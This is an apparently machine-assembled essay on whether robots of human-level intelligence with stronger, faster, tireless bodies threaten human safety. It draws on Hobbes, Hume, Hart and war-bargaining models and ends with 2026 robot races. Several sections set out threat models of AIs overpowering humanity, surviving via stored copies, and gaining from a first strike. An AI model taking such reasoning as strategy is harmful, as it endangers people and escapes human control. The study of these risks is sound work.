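# Whether machines' physical and sensory advantages over humans matter for safety when general intelligence is equal

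## The question and what equal intelligence leaves open

Much of the worry about artificial intelligence concerns machines far smarter than people, and a machine only as smart as a person seems mild by comparison. One view is that an AI no smarter than a person is no more dangerous than a person. Societies already contain billions of human-level minds, some of them hostile, and mostly cope. The opposing view is that a machine with a more capable body has more power than a person of equal intelligence. If it is stronger, senses more, reacts faster and can return to work once damaged parts are replaced, it may be able to do things that no such person could. The dispute is mainly about embodied machines, which sense the physical world and act on it directly, such as driverless cars, drones and humanoid robots.

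In a 2013 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher laid out an argument for AI doom. It holds that disaster is likely if some entity is vastly more powerful than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. A greater-than-human AI would probably be that powerful and would probably have such goals, so disaster is likely once one exists. The argument fails without the premise about power. The essay also makes the reassuring claim that a hostile AI with means and abilities no greater than a human's would be no more worrying than hostile humans already are.

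The careful version of the claim is hard to dispute, but its condition covers means as well as abilities, and a body is a means. The popular version mentions only intelligence, so it leaves out part of what made the careful version convincing.

The rival claim depends on a distinction between intelligence and the overall ability to achieve goals, which Sotala (2012) draws in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. Sotala adopts a definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Taken literally, this would make a strong arm a kind of intelligence, since strong arms help with many goals. Sotala avoids this by tying intelligence to mental faculties and using a broader term, "optimization power", for an agent's overall ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on its allies and resources. The passage doesn't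 mention arms or eyes, but they can reasonably be added to that list. General intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and plan across many kinds of task, apart from the body and senses that serve it.

### Three meanings of "equal"

People who call a machine and a person equally intelligent may mean at least three things. One is *equal answers*, where the two would reach equally good conclusions given unlimited time. Another is *equal pace*, where they do the same amount and quality of mental work in an hour. A third is *equal results*, where they do equally well at the tasks people do, under the conditions in which people do them.

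Suppose two structural engineers would, given enough time, produce the same bridge design with the same margins and mistakes, but one thinks ten times faster. They are equals if the standard is equal answers. But the faster engineer needs only a week for a design that takes the other ten weeks of thought, and in a year does ten years of thinking at the other's pace. A standard that also requires equal pace rules out this difference. Much smaller gaps add up too. Sotala points out that a 10 percent speed advantage gives the faster mind more than an extra month every year.

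The tenfold gap shrinks when the job involves more than thinking. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of the slower engineer's time, and the faster engineer thinks *n* times as fast, then the faster engineer does the whole job 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which Sotala quotes for a program shared among *n* processors. If half the job consists of load tests and site visits, thinking ten times as fast makes the whole job about 1.8 times as fast, and no speed of thought could make it more than twice as fast. How much a faster thinker gains in the physical world therefore depends a good deal on its body.

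The two engineers give equal results on a commission with no deadline, but probably not when they have an hour to decide what to do about a damaged bridge that still has traffic on it. Equal results also depend on physical ability, because an engineer who understands bolts but has no hands cannot tighten one.

AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, separates two similar senses of "human-level" AI. In the looser sense, the AI can reproduce what a human does at any cost and speed. In the stricter sense, it can replace a human at a human's price and in the same situations, which matters for wages and economic growth. AI Impacts considers the looser sense relevant to whether such an AI would seize resources illicitly or cause destruction, which is closer to the question here.

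Unless stated otherwise, "equal intelligence" in this report means that machines and humans reach equally good answers, though not necessarily at the same speed. This definition isolates the effect of bodies and speed, but it somewhat favors the view that machines' advantages matter, because it counts faster thinking as one of them. Someone who finds human-level AI reassuring may be assuming that it thinks at human speed. Arguments from faster thinking don't apply to that person's view, which leaves only arguments from machines' bodies, senses and numbers.

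The assumption of equal intelligence does not describe real machines. Grace (2015) observed in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that an AI's skills develop at different rates, so by the time the weakest one reaches human level, many others will be far past it. The phrase "human-level" wrongly suggests that the AI and a human would be evenly matched. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this unevenness in *A Definition of AGI*, using tests that psychologists designed for people. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they define as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.) GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

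### What definitions of intelligence leave out

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". (An actuator is a device, such as a motor, that turns energy into movement.) But speed is one of their ten equally weighted components, and it includes simple reaction time, the delay before responding to a single expected signal. Equal intelligence, as they define it, therefore includes some equality of speed. However, the scale stops at 100 percent, which a machine reaches by matching an educated adult. A machine that reacts as fast as a person can therefore get the same score as one that reacts a hundred times faster. Machines with perfect scores could also differ physically, since one might have no body while another drove an excavator.

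Other definitions of AGI similarly leave out physical abilities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do nearly any cognitive task that humans can, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that leaving out physical tasks is a value judgement about which tasks count, and that these tasks are on the face of it no harder to specify than mental ones. The exclusion is useful here because it allows the body to vary while intelligence stays fixed. It also means that a finding of "human-level" intelligence under most of these definitions gives almost no information about what the machine can physically do.

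*Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) describes the hypothesis that an AI can reach human-level general intelligence only if it is created in and bound to a physical body that acts on its surroundings. If so, we could not separate a mind from its body and compare it in another. But the hypothesis does not require the body to be as weak or as slow as a human one. Two machines could both learn through bodies, reason equally well, and still differ tenfold in how much they can lift.

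### Two lists of machine advantages

Sotala sorts the possible advantages of digital minds under four headings: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and the handicaps of human reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named ten in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts reproduces the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The items on both lists divide unevenly when sorted by the kind of difference each makes.

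| Kind of advantage | Sotala | Bostrom's list |
|---|---|---|
| Body | None | Longer-lasting, more reliable hardware (processors, not limbs) |
| Senses | None | More sensors |
| Speed | Faster step-by-step processing; no boredom or fatigue | Faster components; faster internal signals; no fatigue |
| Copying | Copies of whole minds; co-operation and communication between them; transfer of skills | Duplication; shared goals; shared memories |
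| Better thinking | More parallel processing and memory; better algorithms; new mental modules; fewer biases | More components; more storage; easier editing; new modules and algorithms |

Freedom from fatigue counts as a speed advantage because it lets a mind do more thinking in a week without making any single thought better. Bostrom's figure that microprocessors run about ten million times faster than neurons also belongs under speed, though it compares the speed of components rather than of thought.

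Bostrom's and Sotala's lists cover the body and senses only briefly. Bostrom gives sensors one sentence, on increasing the flow of data by "adding millions of sensors", and his remarks on lifespan are about brains and chips. Sotala uses "new sensory modalities" to mean mental modules. The example is a "codic cortex", which needs no new sensor and would recognise two differently written programs for the same number sequence as the same piece of code, much as human vision recognises a blue object under yellow or red light. The IEET essay instead takes the phrase to mean a way to reach information now off limits to humans. Neither list has an entry for strength, hands or movement.

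The most likely reason is that both writers were asking about minds that might become much cleverer than people, and such a mind could acquire a body later. When intelligence is equal, the bottom row of the table drops out, since a mind that thinks better is no longer an equal. One of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence drops out for the same reason. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, explains the three forms with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Equal intelligence rules out the better cakes, but it still allows a "speed superintelligence", which does what a human does but faster, and a "collective" one made of many smaller minds. These two are not interchangeable. By the guide's estimate, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching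 side by side would be only slightly faster than one.

Some writers reject the reassuring claim because of the collective route alone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with no more than human abilities could overpower humanity by outnumbering it and gaining more resources, even if they began without bodies. Later in his argument, the AIs recruit human allies, operate robots remotely and build military equipment, so bodies are still part of how they would carry out the threat.

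### How a robot senses, computes and moves

A robot has sensors, a computer and actuators. Cameras capture the shape and position of objects, force and touch sensors register contact, and joint sensors track the robot's own posture and load. The computer combines these noisy, often slightly outdated readings into an estimate of what is where. It predicts the results of various movements, picks one and sends commands to the actuators. The sensors then detect what the movement changed. Engineers call this repeated cycle of sensing, correcting and moving a control loop.

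*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses the example of picking up a glass to illustrate the difference between describing an action and doing it. An AI may be able to explain how to pick up the glass but unable to judge its weight, find a stable grip, notice when it starts to slip or adjust the force. Equal intelligence covers knowing what to do, but the rest depends on sensors, actuators and latency, which is the delay between an event and the response to it. A correct estimate may be useless for control if it arrives too late.

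A machine runs several control loops at once, at very different rates. It sends motor commands every few milliseconds and takes seconds to choose its next action, while sharing out tasks among several machines can take minutes or hours. The quickest reactions may skip planning altogether. A robot hand, for example, can tighten on a slipping glass without consulting any model of the scene. If its reflexes are too slow, the robot will drop the glass even if it reasons very well.

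A machine's sensors and the parts it acts with can also be kilometres apart, unlike a person's eyes and hands. *Physical AI* counts a traffic system as a single physical AI if it estimates congestion from detectors along the roads, changes the signals and checks how the flow responds.

### When an advantage matters for safety

People in this debate often confuse capability, power and danger. A machine's *capability* is what it can do when nobody opposes it. Its *power* is its ability to bring about an outcome even when others resist. Its *danger* depends on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. A forklift can lift more than any weightlifter, but it has no power over anyone because a person can take out the key. It is still dangerous because it can crush somebody's foot.

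A list of things robots do better than people does not by itself settle whether those advantages matter for safety. Danaher's essay similarly concludes that an AI's advantages must be of the right kind to support a doomsday argument. A physical advantage matters for safety if it changes what the machine could do against resistance, how much harm an error does, or how well people can correct the machine. A warehouse robot that distinguishes shades of grey that look identical to people may sort parcels very well without changing any of these.

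The rival claim depends on whether machines' advantages would let them overcome resistance. For example, a robot would have to get through a door while a guard and the guard's colleagues, helped by a good lock, try to keep it shut. Being able to carry more than the guard doesn't show that it could.

Two machines with identical judgement can differ greatly in how dangerous they are because of what is attached to them, even if neither has a hostile goal. Suppose a machine wrongly concludes that a pan is empty. If it only writes text, the result is a false sentence that somebody can delete. If it swings the pan across a kitchen, somebody gets burned, and a faster arm or a heavier pan makes the burn worse. *Physical AI* makes the general point that physical systems have no reset that is both exact and easy. Engineers can restart a simulation from a saved state, but they may have no way to undo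 a chemical spill or restore a contaminated sample.

Correcting a machine depends on people seeing what it is doing, judging it and stepping in. They can do that fairly easily when a plan takes minutes to unfold, but they cannot approve motor commands one at a time. A physical advantage may raise the danger in one way and lower it in another. Quick reactions leave a supervisor less time to object, but they also let a car brake earlier for a child in the road, and extra sensors can give investigators a better record after an incident.

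## Whether roughly equal bodies keep the peace

Philosophers have long asked why the strong don't simply rule the weak. One old answer is that nobody is strong enough to be safe. Even a champion fighter can die of poison, which gives the champion a reason to accept rules that also protect weaker people. If this vulnerability helps restrain people, then a machine that reasons as well as a person but is much harder to hurt may lack a reason for restraint that every person has.

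### Hobbes, Hume and Hart

The best-known version comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes imagines people with roughly equal minds and somewhat unequal bodies living without a government. Some are plainly stronger or quicker-witted than others, but even the weakest "has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks minds are more equal still, because prudence comes from experience, and people gain about the same amount of experience in the same time.

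Hobbes argues that, without a government, equality leads to conflict. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same field become enemies. Each knows that the other might attack, and the most reasonable precaution is to attack first, which Hobbes calls "anticipation". The result is a war of everyone against everyone. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, explains that the strong can't end this war by winning because they remain highly vulnerable to the weak, so no stable hierarchy forms. The fear of death then gives even the strong a reason to accept a government with power over them all, which Hobbes thinks peace requires.

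In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures who live among people but are so inferior in strength, "both of body and mind", that they could never resist us or make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that we would owe them no justice and they could hold no property we had to respect. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reads this passage as adding rough equality of power to Hume's other conditions for justice, moderate scarcity of goods and moderate selfishness. On this reading, justice applies among beings who can hurt one another.

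In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asks which rules any group of people must have if its members want to survive. He starts from five plain facts, two of which concern bodies. People can hurt one another, and they are approximately equal, so nobody can dominate the rest alone for long. As Hart writes, "Even the strongest must sleep at times and, when asleep, loses temporarily his superiority." Hart considers this approximate equality the clearest reason people need a system of mutual restraint and compromise.

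Hart stresses that these facts could have been otherwise. Some animals have shells that make them nearly immune to attack by their own kind, and if people became like that, one obvious reason for a rule against killing would disappear. He also imagines giants, people immensely stronger than others and "better able to dispense with rest", who might gain a lot from aggression and little from restraint. A tireless robot would fit that description fairly well.

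### The same argument for machines

Extending the argument to machines takes only one new premise, the second of these:

1. When each side can seriously hurt the other, each has a reason to accept rules of restraint, even if one is stronger.
2. A machine that doesn't sleep, is hard to injure and can come back from a stored copy has less to fear from people than people have from one another.
3. So such a machine has less of this reason for restraint than a person has.

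A stored copy of a robot's software probably matters more than the robot's strength. In *Hobbesian Equality* (2013), a chapter of *Hobbes Today*, Kinch Hoekstra considers a fighter called Alpha who has only a 1 in 10 chance of dying in any one fight. The chance of surviving seven such fights is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so with one fight a day Alpha will probably be dead within a week, and will almost certainly die if the fighting continues. A robot with the same odds would lose a body about once every ten fights, but if its software is also stored somewhere else, it can return whenever a new body is available.

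Burgos Casas (2025), in *La igualdad en Hobbes y su doble carácter*, makes a similar point about Hobbes's own theory. However many fights a person wins, they are never safe, because without rules nobody can predict how many enemies will come next or what they will try. But if people were immortal, self-preservation would not require them to seek peace or treat others as equals.

A robot would still need a reason to attack people, such as wanting land or electricity they are using. Hart's argument also assumes that everyone involved wants to survive, and a machine might not care whether it does. Threats of destruction would then fail to deter it, however fragile it was. Hart remarks that rules of restraint would be impossible among devils who were "reckless of the cost to themselves". Unlike those devils, a machine that doesn't mind being destroyed may have no wish to harm anybody, but to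 deter it people would have to find something else it cared about, such as finishing its task.

Being hard to hurt also gives a robot less reason to attack. Hobbes's people strike first largely out of fear, and a robot that could survive an attack and recover has less to fear. The humans around it have more reason to be afraid, because they can't easily deter it and might not be able to recover if it attacked. So the greater danger of a first strike may come from the humans.

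### When only the body differs

Hume's creatures are weaker in mind as well as body, so his example doesn't show what happens when minds are equal. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), points out that the relevant equality is in the ability to make resentment felt. Physical strength is only one source of that ability, since people whose minds match their opponents' can also plan, bargain, build weapons, find allies and wait for a better moment.

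Hume then discusses two cases closer to this one. He writes that men acting together have been physically strong enough in every country to keep women in subjection, but that women can commonly break up the men's alliance by persuasion and charm, and so share in the rights of society. He also writes that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted the Europeans to imagine that their relation to these people was like that of humans to animals, and to throw off all restraints of justice.

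The two sides had equal minds in both of Hume's cases, whatever he believed about that, yet in his account women fared much better than colonized people. He overstated how well women fared, since an English wife in 1751 had little control over property, but the contrast is still useful. Men shared households with women and wanted their goodwill, which gave women something to bargain with. The colonists mostly wanted land, which they could take without anyone's goodwill. An equal mind seems to protect a physically weaker party only if that party can inflict losses in a fight or make itself useful to the stronger side.

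### Doubts about the premises

Hobbes may not have meant that people are in fact equal. Hoekstra's chapter collects passages in which Hobbes treats people as naturally unequal in strength, experience, reason and passion. One of Hobbes's laws of nature requires people to acknowledge each other as equals, even "if Nature have made men unequall", because people who think themselves equal will not make peace on other terms. Hoekstra concludes that Hobbes wants people to grant one another equality because they will otherwise fight over who is superior. Risse (2020) presents the same reading in *Dangerous Science*, a paper on whether genetics or AI might undermine ideas about equality.

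If that reading is right, peace would depend on whether machines and people treated each other as equals. A robot's strength would matter less than its willingness to grant people equal standing. People's pride would matter too, since they might reject a lower status even if the machines really were superior.

But granting equality "for peace sake" is good advice only to someone who needs peace. Burgos Casas objects to Hoekstra that the advice presupposes a fact about people, that everyone can die by violence. She accepts that Hobbes also wants people to act as if their remaining inequalities didn't exist, so that they don't provoke one another. *Hobbes on Equality* similarly argues that Hobbes both believed in natural equality and used it for a practical purpose. Burgos Casas's objection is the important one for machines, because a robot with little to fear from war has little reason to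 take Hobbes's advice.

Whether vulnerability keeps the peace depends on how likely each side is to hurt the other and how badly. In 1692 James Tyrrell, a critic whom Hoekstra quotes, fairly mocked the idea that beings are equal if they can do the same things to each other. A fly had once choked a pope, and by this reasoning the two would have been equals if the fly had done it on purpose. A machine can therefore have less reason for restraint than a person without being invulnerable, though a single advantage, such as never sleeping, doesn't remove that reason altogether.

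A more serious problem is that physical strength already decides very little among people. Presidents and generals do not hold power by being physically stronger than others. Hobbes argued that weak people can defeat the strong by forming an alliance, but Tyrrell replied that strong people can form alliances too, which would make the inequality greater than before. Hoekstra concludes that the argument for equality works only for isolated individuals. Differences in power between groups have no such limit, and not every state could easily destroy every other.

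This is a reason to worry less about a single strong robot, since numbers would usually matter more than individual strength in an organised fight. But it also makes rough physical equality less reassuring. Hart notes that once enough people cooperate willingly in a system of law, they can use its power to hold down another group, even a larger one if it can't organise. Slaveholders were no harder to kill than the people they enslaved, but this equality didn't protect enslaved people, because slaveholders had the courts, the weapons and the organisation.

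Both the reassuring view and the alarming one therefore put too much weight on the individual body. A robot's physical advantages would shift power mainly by changing what an organised group could do. Hart's strong man, for example, loses his superiority every night when he sleeps, but a ruler has always been able to post guards in shifts. Robot guards that never slept would make that protection cheaper and, if the ruler could trust them, would remove the old danger of guards turning on the ruler.

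Machines also have weaknesses that people lack. A robot may not sleep, but a battery-powered one has to stop to recharge or swap its battery, and a person who controls the charger has much the same opportunity as one who finds Hart's strong man asleep. Its motors and joints wear out, it can't heal a cut cable, and for now it depends on human labour for upkeep. A stored copy preserves its software and data but not its body, so restoring a destroyed robot depends on who holds the copy and who can supply the hardware. Identical copies can also share a fault, so an attack that works on one might work on thousands, whereas people differ enough that no single trick disables all of them at once.

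The machine is vulnerable in different ways from a person, though this doesn't show that it is equally vulnerable. People can exploit these weaknesses only if they still control the machine's power supply, spare parts and copies when a dispute begins.

### Restraint without fear

Few people refrain from murdering their neighbours because they have worked out the odds. One of Hart's five facts is that people have limited altruism, enough to make rules of restraint possible but not enough to make them unnecessary. Some people follow rules because they care about others or respect the rules for their own sake. A machine with suitable values could likewise refrain from harming people even if it had nothing to fear. Baier gives the human example of children, who have rights under laws that adults make although they couldn't force anyone to respect those rights.

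If machines were far stronger than people, people would be in the position of Hume's creatures, protected mainly by the machines' kindness. Zagorac doubts that kindness protects well enough even among humans. Hume describes this kindness, which he calls humanity, as a feeling that extends to every thinking being, but people mostly act on it for their families and friends, and it doesn't require them to help everyone in need.

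Machines might do better, since engineers can try to train values into them, or worse, since the training may fail without anybody noticing. Fear restrains even an agent with bad values, as long as it has something to lose. For equal minds in unequal bodies, the old argument may establish only that a machine that is hard to deter needs good values, because there is less to restrain it if it doesn't have them.

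### Why unequal strength need not mean war

Political scientists can ask more precisely what unequal strength changes by using the standard bargaining model of war, which James Fearon set out in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things that both sides value, so some deal should exist that both prefer to fighting. The model is meant to explain why they sometimes fail to reach it.

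Suppose a group of machines and a group of people both want the electricity from the same dam, and count its value as 1. If they fight, the machines win all of it with probability *p*. Fighting does harm worth *a* to the machines and *b* to the people, on the same scale. On average, the machines get *p* − *a* from a war, and the people get 1 − *p* − *b*.

The machines therefore prefer any share above *p* − *a* to war. The people prefer peace as long as the machines' share is below *p* + *b*, because they then keep more than they would expect to get by fighting. Any split between those limits is better for both sides than war. The limits are *a* + *b* apart, so a deal is possible whenever war would harm either side, provided that the prize can be divided and neither side likes risk.

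| Machines' chance of winning | Cost to machines | Cost to people | Machines' share in a deal | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.85 to 1 | 0 to 0.15 |

When the machines' chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the range of possible deals shifts but stays the same width, so neither side gains a reason to fight. But the people's share of the electricity falls from about half to between 10 and 30 percent.

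In the model, invulnerability lowers the machines' cost of war, *a*, which falls to about zero if they can replace lost bodies for almost nothing. This halves the range of deals in the example and removes the ones that were best for the people. Some deals remain because the people would still suffer in a war and would accept a worse deal to avoid one. Hart expected much the same of a society with vast inequalities, in which the weak would submit "on the best terms they could make" and live under the protection of the strong.

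The last row of the table shows why peace is a poor measure of safety. When the machines have a 95 percent chance of winning, the people expect to lose more from a war than they would gain, so they would rather avoid one by handing over all the electricity, which is everything the two sides were bargaining over.

### How a war can start anyway

Fearon gives two main reasons why bargaining fails. One is that a side may know something about its own strength that it can't credibly reveal. Suppose the people believe that each side is equally likely to win, while the machines know that their chance of winning is 0.8. The people will concede at most 0.6, but the machines expect 0.7 from fighting. Announcing their strength may not help the machines, because weaker machines would say the same to get a better deal. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might also show the people how to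 defend themselves.

Physical advantages may be easier to check than mental ones. Inspectors can count robots, weigh them and measure how much they can lift. But the inspectors may not learn how well a thousand robots would work together, and a software update could change what every robot of one model can do without changing anything visible.

Fearon's other reason is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Robert Powell developed this point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), where he shows how large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything relevant. In a simple example, the dam will produce power for ten years, each worth 1. The machines have an even chance of winning a war now, but after the first year their chance will rise to 0.8. War does each side damage equal to a tenth of whatever is still at stake.

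If the people fight now, they can expect 5 − 1 = 4. If they wait, they can get at most all of the first year's power, worth 1. For the other nine years, the machines will accept no less than 70 percent, since they could expect that much from fighting. That leaves the people at most 30 percent of 9, or 2.7. Waiting gets them at most 3.7 in total, so they do better by attacking at once.

Both sides would gain from a different deal. If the people took all of the first year's power and a third of each later year's, they would get 4 in total and the machines would get 6, compared with the 4 the machines would get by fighting now. With a slightly larger share for the people, both sides would clearly prefer the deal to war. But after the first year, the machines could expect 6.3 from breaking the deal and fighting, so the people have no reason to believe the machines' promise to keep it. If the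 machines' chance were going to rise less, only to 0.7, the people could get as much as 4.6 without a war.

In this example the weakening side starts the war, though neither side is irrational or especially hostile. In this respect, a steady physical advantage would be less dangerous than a fast-growing one. People might attack machines no stronger than themselves because they expected the machines to become much stronger soon.

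Speed creates a similar problem by rewarding surprise. Suppose two sides are evenly matched, but whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. If war does each side damage worth 0.1 of the prize, either side can expect 0.55 from striking first. No division of the prize gives both of them that much, since their demands add up to 1.1. Peace is stable here only if the advantage of going first is smaller than the combined damage of war. This formalizes Hobbes's idea of anticipation. Machines that could attack before anyone responded would increase the advantage of going first, and cheap replacement bodies would reduce the damage that offsets it.

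### Goldstein and Salib on humans and AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to this question in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. He considers AI with broadly human capabilities, so his argument doesn't depend on machines being much cleverer than people. He expects hidden strength to be a particular problem because AI capabilities are hard to measure. He also expects trouble with commitments because those capabilities could grow quickly and in jumps.

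Goldstein adds that human enemies often limit their wars by settling on obvious stopping points, such as a river or a ban on one type of weapon, but AIs and humans might not find the same ones obvious. To make war less likely, he proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their improvement, designing AI systems to resemble humans, and letting them take part in democratic institutions.

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose another remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would change little. Instead, they would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages,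 as corporations can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and each side would lose future gains by attacking.

The emphasis on small trades addresses a difficulty that Hoekstra describes in Hobbes. Repeated dealings can teach selfish parties to cooperate, but only if the early ones carry little risk. For Hobbes's people they rarely do, because anyone in a first meeting may well have to kill or be killed. An AI that sells an hour's work for a small payment risks very little, and so does the buyer.

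Both applications treat humans and AIs as two sides, but real conflicts would probably mix them, with some people and machines opposing others. A company might want its robots to win a contest against a rival, and the robots might have no cause of their own. The models also assume that AIs have lasting goals that conflict with people's. If training gave AIs goals that people shared, there would be little to bargain over.

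Trade also keeps the peace only while people have something that the machines want and can't get more easily by force. The proposal may work against Goldstein's advice to limit rapid shifts in power. AIs that own property can use it to buy more computers and robots, so the same rights that make peace profitable could make them stronger. People who foresaw this might have a reason to attack early, as in the example of the dam.

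A contract needs an enforcer. Hart points out that organised punishment works because those who keep the law are normally stronger than those who break it. A court could make a robot pay damages as long as people controlled its bank account, its electricity and the police. If robots became strong enough to ignore the court, they would honour a contract only when they had some other reason to.

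## Strength, speed, endurance and dexterity compared

Whether a robot could ignore a court depends partly on what its body can do. In 2026 humanoid robots outran the fastest people on record at several distances. Some of those machines then crashed because they couldn't stop, and robots were still clumsy with keys, plugs and plastic bags.

### The races of 2026

Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in 2025. Only 6 of the 21 entrants finished, and the fastest took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. In April 2026 a robot called Lightning, from the phone maker Honor, won in 50:26, faster than the human world record of 57:20. It steered itself, but Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that it hit a barricade near the end and fell, and people helped it up. The two runners-up also steered themselves and beat the human record,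 finishing in about 51 and 53 minutes, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026).

The World Humanoid Robot Games followed in August, also in Beijing, with 2,056 robots. The table compares the best times, from Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026), with the men's world records.

| Distance | Best robot | Robot's average speed | Human record | Human's average speed |
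|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s | 9.58 s | 10.4 m/s |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 10.5 m/s | 43.03 s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 2:21.64 | 10.6 m/s | 3:26.00 | 7.3 m/s |
| Half-marathon (April) | 50:26 | 7.0 m/s | 57:20 | 6.1 m/s |

The robots ran 1,500 metres at about the same average speed as 400 metres, whereas the average speed of the human record is about 22 percent lower over the longer distance. The robots' lead is therefore much larger at 1,500 metres than in the sprints. They ran the half-marathon much more slowly, though that race took place four months earlier.

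Several machines are now faster than the human records. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reported that all four robots in the 400-metre final beat the human time.

Sources disagree about how much the sprinters improved. One Global Times report and Khaleej Times' *Chinese robot Tiangong Ultra beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* (2026) give the best 100-metre time of 2025 as 21.50 seconds, while another Global Times report (2026) gives it as "over 12 seconds". The slower time is almost certainly right, because the best robot of 2025 ran 400 metres in 88.03 seconds, an average of about 22 seconds per 100 metres.

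The jumps improved even more. In a year, the best standing high jump rose from 0.96 to 3.40 metres and the best standing long jump from 1.25 to 4.83 metres. News reports compared the high jump with the human record of 2.45 metres, but that record is for a different event, in which jumpers take a run-up and must clear a bar. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* notes more generally that the robots competed in their own categories and under their own conditions.

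The robots did much worse at lifting. The winner of the weightlifting event raised 16 kilograms, according to EssentiallySports' *Wild Scenes as Robot Taken Out of Competition by Stretcher* (2026), while an empty men's Olympic barbell weighs 20 kilograms. Another robot picked up 15 kilograms, lurched forward and fell headfirst into the judges' table. Machines in general are far stronger than people, but a forklift has a wide, heavy base. A two-legged robot needs balance as well as strength, because it has to keep the combined weight of its body and the load above its feet.

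### Where the speed came from

Part of the improvement came from the robots' legs. Running speed is stride length multiplied by stride rate, so a robot with longer legs runs faster if they swing through the same angle at the same rate. Honor's engineers lengthened Lightning's legs from 95 centimetres in April to 105 centimetres before the August games. All else equal, that would make it about a tenth faster. Khaleej Times, citing Chinese state media, reports that Lightning reached 14.5 metres per second in a test.

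Cooling matters because an electric motor's turning force rises in proportion to its current, while the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the force produces four times the heat. Most motors can tolerate that for a few seconds, but over 50 minutes they need to shed the heat, and Lightning uses a liquid-cooling system to do this.

Better manufacturing helped too. Alan Fern, an Oregon State University roboticist quoted in Smithsonian magazine, thinks the half-marathon reflected the state of Chinese robot manufacturing more than any scientific advance. Nakamura (2026) describes in *現実世界と向き合うための「手」に注目するロボット企業たち* how China's electric-car industry gives makers of robot hands a ready supply of small motors and batteries.

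The control software mostly learns by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries movements, receives a score for each attempt and adjusts itself to repeat whatever scored well. Engineers usually run these attempts in a simulator, where falls do no damage and years of practice take days. Smith recounts in *Handle with care* that OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019 after some 13,000 years of simulated practice. The method can produce movements that nobody designed. One small robot at the games ran with its arms raised near its face, and a motion-control engineer told reporters that this style had emerged from reinforcement learning.

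Humanoid robots don't need general intelligence to perform well in athletic events. A car is faster than any of them and isn't intelligent. A controller for running only has to keep the robot upright and moving forward on a flat, marked track, with nobody trying to interfere. Michael Milford, a robotics professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *2,000 humanoid robots take part in robot olympics* (2026), called the competing robots "capable in very specific and somewhat contrived events".

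The relay showed how narrow the skill is. Four sprints at 8.64 seconds each would take about 35 seconds, but the winning team took 4 minutes 11 seconds to complete the 4 × 100 metres, and no other team finished. A team member said one of the biggest difficulties was handing over the baton on a track 2.1 metres wide, where large robots could easily collide.

### Crashes, fires and falls

Many of the fastest robots had no good way to stop. They ran into a cushion at the end of the track and fell over, and staff carried some of them away on stretchers. One robot lost its balance just after running 100 metres in 9.39 seconds and crashed into the buffer wall. Another hit the cushioned wall in training and nearly broke in half, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot Snaps In Half After Full-Speed Crash At 'Robot Olympics' Training* (2026). Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a robot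 sprinting at the 2026 pace must lose about six times as much energy to stop as one of the same weight at the 2025 pace.

Some of the other robots collapsed when the starting pistol fired, and others tripped and broke into pieces. Reuters photographs in Geo News' *Faster, stronger, (occasionally) upright* (2026) show a firefighter and staff putting out a robot that caught fire after a 100-metre heat.

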